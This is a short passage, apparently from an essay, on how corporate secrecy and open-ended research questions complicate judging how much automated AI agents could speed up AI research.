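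Secrecy distorts the comparison further. A company gains prestige by publishing a proof but may lose an advantage by publishing a better training method, so the best automated AI research could go unpublished. It is also unclear how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions of the kind Kirgis and colleagues set. Agents with poor judgment could speed up progress a great deal if most of it comes from improving measurable quantities, but if it depends on occasional new ideas whose value no benchmark measures in advance, they would mostly refine what people had already invented.
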